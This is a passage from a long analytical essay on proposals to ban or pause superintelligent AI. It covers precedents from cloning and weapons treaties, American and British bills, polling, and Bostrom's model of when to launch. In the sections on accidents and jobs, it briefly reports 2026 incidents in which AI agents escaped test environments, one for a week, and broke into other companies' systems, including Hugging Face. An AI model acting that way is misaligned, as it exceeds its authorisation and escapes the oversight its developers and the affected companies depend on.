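The full Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but the deadlock returned in 2004 and the states gave up on a treaty. In March 2005 they instead adopted a declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on governments to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, wording that each side could interpret in its own way. The declaration is not binding, and Britain continued to license research cloning.

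Even so, nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a baby in the two decades since. Isasi and Annas had thought that the world might have a ban in practice without a treaty, because several countries had offered to be havens for research cloning but none for reproductive cloning. The procedure was also dangerous, and few people want a child who is genetically identical to them.

This is only mildly encouraging for the bans now under discussion, because demand for what they would prohibit is much higher. Companies are spending enormous sums on stronger AI, and some parents already pay for a few points of predicted IQ. The talks also show the risk of attaching a disputed prohibition to a popular one. The American AI bill similarly combines a permanent ban with an immediate pause, so a legislator who supports only the ban would have to vote on both.

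### The gene-edited babies of 2018

Isasi and Annas also worried about researchers who move to countries with weaker rules. They describe an experiment that Jamie Grifo, an American fertility specialist, sponsored in China because he could not legally do it at home. The team moved the nuclei of an infertile woman's early embryos into another woman's eggs. The infertile woman became pregnant with three fetuses. Doctors removed one to improve the chances of the other two, but both died. China outlawed the technique soon after the experiment drew publicity in 2003.

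China's health ministry also issued rules that year forbidding clinics to alter the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction. He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, broke these rules when he edited the embryos that became the twins born in 2018. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to disable the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. A third edited child was born in 2019. The experiment was meant to prevent disease, so it is not a case of drastic enhancement, but it shows that a ban on the technique did not stop a scientist from using it.

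A journalist, not an inspector, exposed the experiment. On 25 November 2018 Antonio Regalado reported in MIT Technology Review that he had found He Jiankui's gene-editing trial in a public Chinese registry. The Associated Press reported the births within hours, and He released videos he had already prepared. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans but had not made them public.

The ministry's rule carried no prison sentence, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine without a licence. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan (then about $430,000), and convicted two colleagues. It also found that someone had forged the ethics committee's approval (Annas 2021, *Genome Editing 2020*). In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

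In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov became the next scientist to announce that he wanted to create more gene-edited babies. He did not go ahead, and according to Annas the Russian authorities forbade the experiment.

Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have since said that they want to edit embryos, though no company has announced the birth of a baby from an edited embryo. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Preventive, the best-funded embryo-editing startup, had considered working in countries that allow the procedure, such as the United Arab Emirates. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, told Le Monde in May 2026 that preventive editing, if safe, could be "one of the most important health technologies of the century" (reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society).

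The prohibition has mostly held since 2018, partly because scientists agree that the technique is unsafe. As base editing becomes more accurate, that reason weakens, and supporters of a ban will have to rely more on arguments that would apply even to a safe procedure. Those arguments are much more disputed.

### Blinding lasers and germ weapons

Two weapons treaties without provisions for inspectors had very different results. One is a protocol that governments agreed on in 1995, which bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The United States had been developing lasers that could blind, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale. No one has shown that the protocol has been broken, and blinding lasers have not become a normal weapon of war.

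The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, in 1972 and secretly broke it. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organisation that worked on plague, smallpox and anthrax for the military. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

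Part of the explanation is what each treaty prohibits. The laser protocol prohibits using or transferring the weapons, but not developing them. If an army used them, the blinded soldiers would be evidence. The germ weapons treaty also covers work inside laboratories, where equipment that can make germ weapons can also make vaccines.

States also expected to gain less from breaking the ban on blinding lasers than from breaking the ban on germ weapons. The laser ban took little away from armies, because they could keep the lasers they valued most, for measuring distances, guiding bombs and damaging sensors. Soviet leaders thought that germ weapons could be decisive, and many of them assumed that the United States was cheating too.

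A ban on superintelligence would resemble the germ weapons treaty in that it would prohibit development, which can take place in the same buildings as lawful work, and some leaders would expect a decisive advantage from breaking it. Supporters of a ban can reply that inspectors might have caught the Soviet Union cheating, and that inspectors could for now find the largest AI projects by their chips and electricity use. But the Soviet program, Biopreparat, stayed hidden for about 15 years despite its size, and an AI project that needed fewer people would have fewer potential defectors to expose it.

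### The American bills after the midterm elections

Neither version of the American bill has moved beyond committee. The Standard reports that the Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

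They will do so in a friendlier Congress. When the bill came out, Republicans controlled both chambers and it had little chance of passing. In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had been a major factor in their choice. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, wants the ban to top the party's agenda from the first day.

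Those majorities are still too small to pass the bill over the opposition of President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. That would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

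Not all Democrats want a ban either. Lau and colleagues describe the party's AI policy as unclear, and some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI to protect their own powers. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is revising a narrower bill that would require developers to disclose AI systems that help build their successors and submit them to audits. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus that aims to limit AI's dangers without losing American leadership. These efforts have a better chance than the ban, and they could either make it easier to pass later or satisfy legislators who might otherwise have supported it.

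The Los Angeles Times reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who was speaking for himself. Their employers' chief executives have called for slower development or more oversight, which is a much weaker demand.

### The Trump administration and China

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He uses the word for AI in general, so he may not have meant machines that exceed people at everything. His policy is clearer, since Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would require federal approval for the most advanced ones. Trump has also announced an "AI Force"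 and an AI czar, and in June he created a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

His main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage. The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though not about a ban. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that, according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control".

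A developer can agree to keep AI under control and still make it far more capable, as long as the developer believes it will obey. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require both countries to stop training larger models and to admit each other's inspectors. Neither country has publicly offered anything close to that, although a general agreement on control would give negotiators a starting point.

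### The British bill and the House of Lords

The British government rejected Sobel's bill before he had formally presented it. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support the ban but was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security. The House of Commons listed the bill for a second reading, its first full debate, on Friday 13 November. Bills like this are taken last on such Fridays, and a single objection can stop one that MPs have not had time to debate. The bill has not become law and almost certainly won't without the government's help.

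Its supporters include 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, Robin Butler, who all signed the letter to Burnham, according to The Next Web's *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (2026). The signatories also asked him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a treaty. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, also wants a treaty, but one for the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence" and "not a ban on innovation", as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

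When ministers rejected a proposed power to shut down a dangerous AI in an emergency, a spokesperson said that blocking models in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). This is true, and the same objection applies to a national ban on development, but not to an international agreement, which the bill would require the government to seek.

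Peers debated an international moratorium on superintelligence on 29 January 2026, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans ministers had for one (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ten peers spoke before the minister replied, and about half supported a moratorium or prohibition. Lord Strasburger called it "our only hope", however hard it would be to agree and enforce.

Those who doubted that a ban could work mostly accepted the danger. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, who had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, thought it unenforceable and suggested giving the institute legal power to test companies' models. Lord Markham feared that if Britain and its allies stopped, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build a superintelligence first, because a superintelligence would need fewer resources than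 a nuclear weapon and be easier to hide.

Markham objects to a one-sided moratorium, but Hunt asked about an international one. Markham is also wrong, for now, about the resources that training requires, though he could become right if research keeps reducing the computing power it takes.

Supporters were too optimistic about their precedents. International investigators found that Syria used sarin again in 2017, four years after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Hunt praised and over 98 per cent of countries have ratified. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, was first signed in 1987 and took until 2009 to gain every UN member, not two years as Lord Clement-Jones said. It still worked very well, partly because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned gases. Developers of superintelligence have no obvious substitute to sell, unless Aguirre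 is right that less autonomous systems could provide most of the benefits.

Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, did not commit to a moratorium. She defended the policy of regulating most AI where people use it, through existing regulators, and would not speculate about new laws.

### What the polls measured

American support for stopping AI development ranged from 30 to 68 per cent in polls published in September 2026, and much of the difference comes from how the polls worded their questions and answers. The highest figure is in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Data for Progress, a left-leaning firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill, which combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, and let them only support it, oppose it or decline to choose. The lowest figure is in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*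 (2026), which offered four answers, including slowing AI development down.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for Politico. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which asked about the speed of AI development, among other things.

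| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, early September | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First, 13–15 September | Pause because AI is already advanced enough, or continue because more powerful AI will bring great benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
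| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Four options, including "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 8 October | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 per cent wanted companies to stop or slow down. Many people who prefer slowing down would presumably accept a pause if the only alternative were doing nothing, which would explain the higher figures elsewhere. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows them down, is more popular than any kind of halt, with 86 per cent in favour in the Quinnipiac poll.

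A pause on powerful AI would affect far more than a ban on superintelligence would. The survey question closest to such a ban is described in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), which reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. Voters who oppose building these systems may not support imprisoning people for it.

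Republican voters matter most, because Congress can't override a veto without Republican votes. Data for Progress found that 63 per cent of them supported the bill. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, however, Public First found that only 44 per cent supported a pause, while 40 per cent supported continuing. Almost half of Trump's voters also said that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). An agreement that bound China might therefore keep more support than a purely American ban.

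Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In each of the six countries, 45 to 51 per cent wanted a pause and 31 to 40 per cent wanted to continue.

### Accidents as warnings

A ban would need support for decades, and the support found in the polls may not last, because they followed a summer of alarming news. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne think AI accidents could provide more durable support. They argue that preventing small accidents may backfire, because the public will not demand a ban if it never sees AI do harm, and the first serious accident might then kill everyone. They suggest it could be better to let some accidents happen and use each one to argue for stopping the research.

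Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object that this would expose people to serious harm for a ban that might never come and might not be needed. They also doubt that it would work. Companies could describe a small accident as a fixable fault, while a very large one could leave nobody able to respond. There might be no warning if a dangerous system behaved well until it was strong enough to win.

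The incidents of 2026 partly answer the last objection, since they were warnings that people survived. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the British AI minister, lists cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, OpenAI's agent was outside its test area for a week before the company noticed.

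OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and by 8 September legislators in both countries had announced or introduced bans. MeriTalk reports that Sanders' office cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as reasons for the bill. Ten House members from both parties cited escaped agents when they urged their leaders to speed up other AI bills. Warnings from inside the industry added to the pressure. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

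But governments mostly responded with plans for testing, reporting and better security. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a new kind of security incident and predicted that such incidents would become more common. It treated the accident as a manageable problem, which is close to what Sterri and Skjelbred expected. A worse accident might change more minds. Narayan notes that the length of hacking tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a fivefold increase in a year, so later accidents could do much more damage.

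The moral objection applies only to people who would let accidents happen. The companies involved in the 2026 incidents were already trying to prevent them and then disclosed them, so people could use the incidents as warnings without anyone leaving a system unsafe. Laws that require prompt disclosure would provide the same warnings without adding to the danger. They would also make it harder to hide accidents the way Soviet officials hid the one at Sverdlovsk.

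### Lost jobs as a source of support

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on unemployment to build support for a freeze on AI. If AI replaces workers faster than they can retrain, many will become angry, and some will not bother to retrain because they expect AI to take the next job too. Unions, small businesses and others who have never campaigned about AI safety would then have a reason to join forces across borders. They could demand that governments freeze AI at its current level, which would also protect people from superintelligence.

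Automation has to displace workers quickly to build support for a ban. If jobs disappear slowly, new ones replace some of them, governments can offer small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not keeping up. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

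They admit that this is ethically dubious but think it better than allowing accidents, because society generally lets firms replace workers with machines. They also warn that unemployed experts might help terrorists, angry voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, and tension between countries might raise the risk of war and of a failure to cooperate on AI. The plan would also need some campaigners to speed up automation while others organised its victims. If workers found out, they would have good reason to distrust both groups.

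The labour data of 2026 look like the slow version. *1m+ missing jobs*, an Axios article from November 2026, describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicts. AI is one possible cause. The gap comes from companies not hiring, rather than from layoffs. Unlike workers at a closed factory, who already know one another and have a union, applicants who never got a job have no workplace in common and can't be sure that AI was the reason.

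Even so, fear of losing work is widespread. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said that protecting workers should be a high priority for the government's AI policy, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Sterri and Skjelbred think a well-founded expectation of mass unemployment could be enough to start a movement, so the slow job losses so far do not rule one out.

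Such a movement might not ask for a ban on research. When Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, they won limits on how studios could use AI, while technology companies kept building it. Workers gain directly from compensation or from rules about use, and a government could offer either while research continued. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a ban on deployment alone would leave investors free to fund stronger systems and wait for the rules to change.

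Events in 2026 suggest that a movement against AI based on unemployment could also form too late. People who expect such a movement argue that AI should disrupt the job market before it threatens humanity, because companies must sell useful products to pay for each new model. But that year AI agents were already escaping from tests and breaking into other companies' computers while most office workers still had their jobs, though the agents were nowhere near able to overpower humanity.

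## What a ban on strong AI would cost, and when to lift it

An effective ban would also deprive people of any good the banned machines could do. Opponents think this loss would be enormous. Many supporters accept that it could be, and want a ban that can be lifted. How long the ban should last depends on how quickly researchers can reduce the danger and on whose lives count.

### What opponents think people would lose

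The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded to the American bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. In *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF president Daniel Castro argues that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. He warns that China would not stop developing more capable AI. He also thinks many of the worst dangers remain speculative and wants safety research to continue alongside development.

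Castro gives no figures, but even a small effect on growth would add up. Suppose strong AI would raise the growth of average income from 2 to 3 per cent a year. After ten years without it, incomes would be about 9 per cent lower than they could have been.

Castro also says AI's benefits are already tangible. Those benefits come from existing systems, which a ban on superintelligence probably wouldn't affect. His objection applies more directly to the pause in the same bill, which would stop companies from improving their largest models.

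In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure all diseases and restore the old to youthful health, as well as speeding up growth. He thinks it could also protect humanity from other catastrophes, for example by helping governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries that a ban would also forbid useful machines that endanger nobody. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate hosted by Shapira, he discussed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence with Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Ball imagined a system that had solved the open problems of mathematics, sped up many sciences and outperformed every lawyer and programmer. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think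 it would be dangerous. Under the American bill, its legality would depend on how many other fields the regulator listed.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, Ball had called the statement counterproductive and silly when it came out, and said that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". In the debate he said that researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so some group would need permission to do so. That group would have a monopoly, which Ball also considers dangerous. The bills and draft treaties partly support him, since a real ban would need inspectors and prison sentences, and the 30-word statement mentions neither.

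### What less powerful AI could provide

Tegmark answered that people do not have to choose between more AI and less, because developers could keep building tools that people can control and leave superintelligence until later. His examples include AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and helps scientists find drugs, and self-driving cars, which he thinks could soon save more than a million lives a year. Neither requires a machine that outperforms people at everything. His estimate for self-driving cars is optimistic, though. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, so the cars would have to replace nearly every human driver and hardly ever crash.

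AlphaFold works well partly because scientists can check a predicted protein shape against a measured one. Ageing is a much larger collection of problems. An AI that interpreted experimental results across all of biology and used them to choose its own next experiments would come close to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence that Aguirre wants to forbid. People using several specialised tools could do the same work, but probably more slowly.

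Tools might not be much slower than a superintelligence at first. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. A superintelligence could design better treatments, but doctors might still need years to find out whether the treatments extended anyone's life. Supporters of a ban can therefore reasonably say that tools would provide many of the benefits. Their case is weaker for the very long lives that Bostrom hopes for, which his argument mainly depends on.

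### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Forgoing superintelligence is not safe either, because everyone now alive will then die of other causes.

His model counts only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a failed launch kills them all at once. A successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If p is the chance of failure, launching now is better than never launching when:

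(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97 per cent. If a successful launch would give people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

Hardly anyone has to choose between building strong AI now and never building it, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. In his calculation, safety research reduces the risk p by a fixed proportion each year, but one person in 40 dies each year. If the yearly reduction is 10 per cent, a 20 per cent risk falls to 18 per cent after one year. The table gives some of his results for the wait that maximises average lifespan.

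| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and research progresses at a moderate pace. If research makes no progress, waiting gains nothing, and if it progresses very fast, the danger soon becomes small enough to accept.

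In Bostrom's analysis, someone who cares less about the distant future gives less weight to centuries of extra life and so usually waits longer to launch. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, valuing each later year 3 per cent less changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. People should launch sooner if life afterwards would be better as well as longer, and later if they dislike gambling with their lives.

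Even in the cautious versions, people launch while there is still a lot of danger. In one, Bostrom combines the 3 per cent discount with a life twice as good after launch and a moderate dislike of gambling. He calculates that if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people should wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 20.6 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom's most practical suggestion is to move quickly towards AGI and slow down just before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent.

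If he is right, a pause starting today would use up time and political support that would be more valuable later. But he also says the leading developers are only a few months apart, so a company that stopped for 1.3 years would lose its lead. The late pause he favours would need an agreement between rivals, and governments could hardly negotiate one and train its inspectors in the few months after a company finished the system. Much of what the draft treaties would create would therefore have to exist already.

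### What a year's delay would have to achieve

These results depend mainly on the current death rate. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day. That comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of everyone alive.

Suppose a launch today would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise give the survivors very long lives. Of the 62 million people who would die during a year's delay, 80 per cent, or about 50 million, would have survived a launch today. To make up for this, the delay has to reduce the risk by at least:

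0.75% × 0.8 = 0.6 percentage points

In a population of about 8.2 billion, a cut in risk of that size saves 50 million lives on average, as many as are lost to the delay. If a year of research could reduce the risk from 20 to 19 per cent, people alive now would gain by waiting.

Bostrom's model requires a cut of about 2 points instead, because it assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. He chose that rate to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but it implies over 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The real death rate starts lower and rises as people now alive grow old, so the model overstates how many would die during a short delay. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's best wait is 8 months. If the death rate stayed at 0.75 per cent, his formula would give about 11 years. The right answer lies between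 the two, probably closer to 11 years because the death rate would rise only gradually.

The result also depends on how many years a successful launch would add to each person's life. Suppose it added only 20. During a year's delay, 0.75 per cent of people would lose an 80 per cent chance of those 20 years, an average loss of 0.12 years a person. But if the launch was going to fail, the delay would give everyone one more year of life. At a 20 per cent risk of failure, that is an average gain of 0.2 years a person. The delay would therefore be worthwhile even if research made no progress. The gain and loss are equal when a successful launch would add about 33 years.

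So the case for hurrying depends on superintelligence defeating ageing, not just improving medicine. It also requires the treatments to reach nearly everyone. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader suggests that only the world's 3,000 billionaires might get them, in which case average life expectancy would rise by about four hours.

### Future generations and consent

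Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that people who may live in the far future matter enormously. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds it striking that Bostrom now counts only people alive today. Bostrom set the longtermist perspective aside for later work. He writes that he would not endorse counting only present people as the whole of morality, but he thinks that view deserves some weight and wanted to study it by itself.

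Haggstrom also objects that the model reduces what people want to a long and pleasant life. He thinks an average person would refuse the chance to live to 1,000 if it came with a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse. Bostrom does consider people's concern for relatives but expects it to roughly cancel out, since the old may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want to hurry for their grandparents'. This leaves out descendants not yet born.

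In the discussion, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit raises a related weakness in the comparison with surgery. A doctor needs the patient's agreement, but the model leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom replies that the patient would still decide and that the calculation only informs the choice. However, launching superintelligence would affect everyone, including those who refused. Haggstrom would first require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, but not unanimity, because that would amount to a complete ban.

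Another reader points to a footnote in which Bostrom says p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simplest model, a plan certain to kill 97 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would then be equivalent to a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find such a plan monstrous. Bostrom answers that the simple model shows when average lifespan would rise, not when a risk is acceptable. That reply is fair, but it also means that quoting the 97 per cent figure as a tolerable risk would be a mistake.

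One reader rebuilt Bostrom's model to see how a little concern for future generations would change the wait before launch. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, they would wait about 11 years instead of 8 months, even at Bostrom's high death rate. The risk at launch would then be about 6 per cent instead of 19, and their life expectancy would still be about 1,008 years. The reader also found that one of the published waits, 14.3 years, should have been 31.4.

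Counting future generations also lowers the break-even point, because only people alive now die during a delay, while a lower risk of extinction benefits everyone who would come later too. If all future generations together count as much as the people now alive, a year's delay has to cut the risk by only 0.3 percentage points to break even. If they count 99 times as much, it has to cut the risk by only 0.006 points.

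*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes calculations like the second one. It argues that hardly anyone would accept a devastating war because somebody had calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years, since nobody can predict that far ahead. This is a good reason not to settle the matter by counting trillions of imagined people, but extinction's effect on later generations is unusually easy to predict. Even counting only the children and grandchildren of people now alive would favour a longer wait.

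### A risk run once and a risk run every year

So far, the break-even calculation has left out the risk that a nuclear war or an engineered disease destroys humanity while it waits. Superintelligence might prevent such a disaster. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished a step risk, which people take once by making a change, from a state risk, which they face for as long as they remain in the same situation.

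A state risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up over 223 years to the same amount as a step risk of 20 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it takes about 22 years. If a successful launch would remove the yearly risk, a permanent ban would eventually expose humanity to more danger than the launch it prevented.

This is a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a temporary one, as the next table shows. The second column gives the smallest cut in a 20 per cent risk that would justify one year's delay. The third gives the risk level at which people should stop waiting, assuming that the risk falls by a tenth each year.

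| What counts | Cut needed in the first year | Stop waiting at a risk of about |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 0.6 points | 7% |
| Future generations, as much as people alive now | 0.3 points | 3.6% |
| Future generations, 99 times as much | 0.006 points | 0.08% |
| The same, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.09 points | 1.1% |

The yearly state risk matters most to people who care about the distant future, because without it they would wait until the launch was almost perfectly safe. The 0.1 per cent figure is only an example, and nobody knows the real one. It could rise during a ban, since people would still have existing dangerous AI systems. But even if the state risk were 1 per cent a year, another year's delay would be justified as long as research in that year cut a 20 per cent step risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

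The distinction also makes superintelligence look better than it should, because it assumes that people would have to take the step only once. If one company launched a safe system and others could still build their own, each new system would add to the danger. The first launch would end the risk only if the system, or the government that controlled it, stopped everyone else from making a dangerous one, and many people would object to giving anyone that power.

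### Conditions for ending a ban

Legislators can't measure the risk precisely, so a law has to use some other test for when to lift the ban. The main proposals differ in what they would require and who would decide.

| What has to happen | Proposal | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | 2025 Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody named |
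| A federal regulator sets safety rules | Pause on advanced AI in the American bill | The new department |
| A developer shows that its system's dangers are acceptably small | Tegmark's licensing plan | Independent experts |
| A chosen year arrives | AI Futures Project | Nobody needs to |
| Nothing, because the ban is permanent | American ban on superintelligence | Congress, if it repeals the law |

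The statement's two conditions match what its supporters care about, but both conditions are vague. A government would have to decide how many scientists make a broad consensus, and whether to count those who work for AI companies, who know the systems best but may profit from a favourable answer. It would also have to decide which countries' publics to ask, since Americans might accept a machine that other countries feared. Polls would not settle this unless people agreed on the question to ask. The Center for AI Safety reports that about two thirds of American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence at least until someone proved it safe and controllable, so many of them might change their minds if scientists proved that it was.

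As long as nobody has the authority to declare that the conditions for lifting the prohibition have been met, opponents of superintelligence can always say that they haven't been. But DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* goes too far in claiming that the prohibition is permanent in effect because nobody can cleanly meet either condition. Scientists have reached broad agreement on contested subjects such as climate change, and a referendum could measure public support.

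The condition for ending the American pause is much easier to check, because anyone can see whether the regulator has issued its rules. But the systems can remain dangerous even after the rules are issued. Congress could strengthen the condition by requiring the new department's board of expert advisers to confirm publicly that the rules are adequate.

Tegmark would permit a new AI system only after its company had shown independent experts that the harms were small enough, as drug companies do before they sell a medicine. In the debate, he said that such a law need not define superintelligence. He compared the requirement with nuclear power, where a company may not start building a reactor until it has calculated that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

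Ball replied that regulators check an aircraft's engines and other parts against detailed standards that engineers developed through experience, rather than asking the maker to prove that the plane will never crash. General-purpose AI has no such standards yet. He also expects an agency with this much power to come under pressure to block systems for other reasons, such as the jobs they might replace.

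Reactor engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown partly because they know how often pumps and valves fail. AI companies have no comparable figures, so for now Tegmark's plan would work much like a ban on the most powerful systems. But regulators could lift the restriction gradually, approving one system at a time as the evidence improved.

Bostrom also favours basing the decision on tests, but his paper shows how precise they might need to be. The tests in his model can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Someone who counted only people alive now would want to know whether the risk was above or below about 7 per cent, and someone who cared about future generations might need to detect a risk of 1 per cent or less.

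Ending a ban on a fixed date requires no tests or judges. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). At least a tenth of the people now alive will have died by then. If developers could otherwise launch it today with a 20 per cent risk, the delay would benefit people now alive only if it cut the risk to about 11 per cent or less. That seems possible with 14 years of serious research, but the delay would end in 2040 whether or not the research had succeeded.

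Supporters also disagree about whether a ban should be permanent. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* answers the objection that no ban is really permanent by saying that some people do want a permanent ban and make useful allies. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no time limit but seem to want superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetically enhanced people have worked out how to make it safe.

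### Whether a ban could last too long

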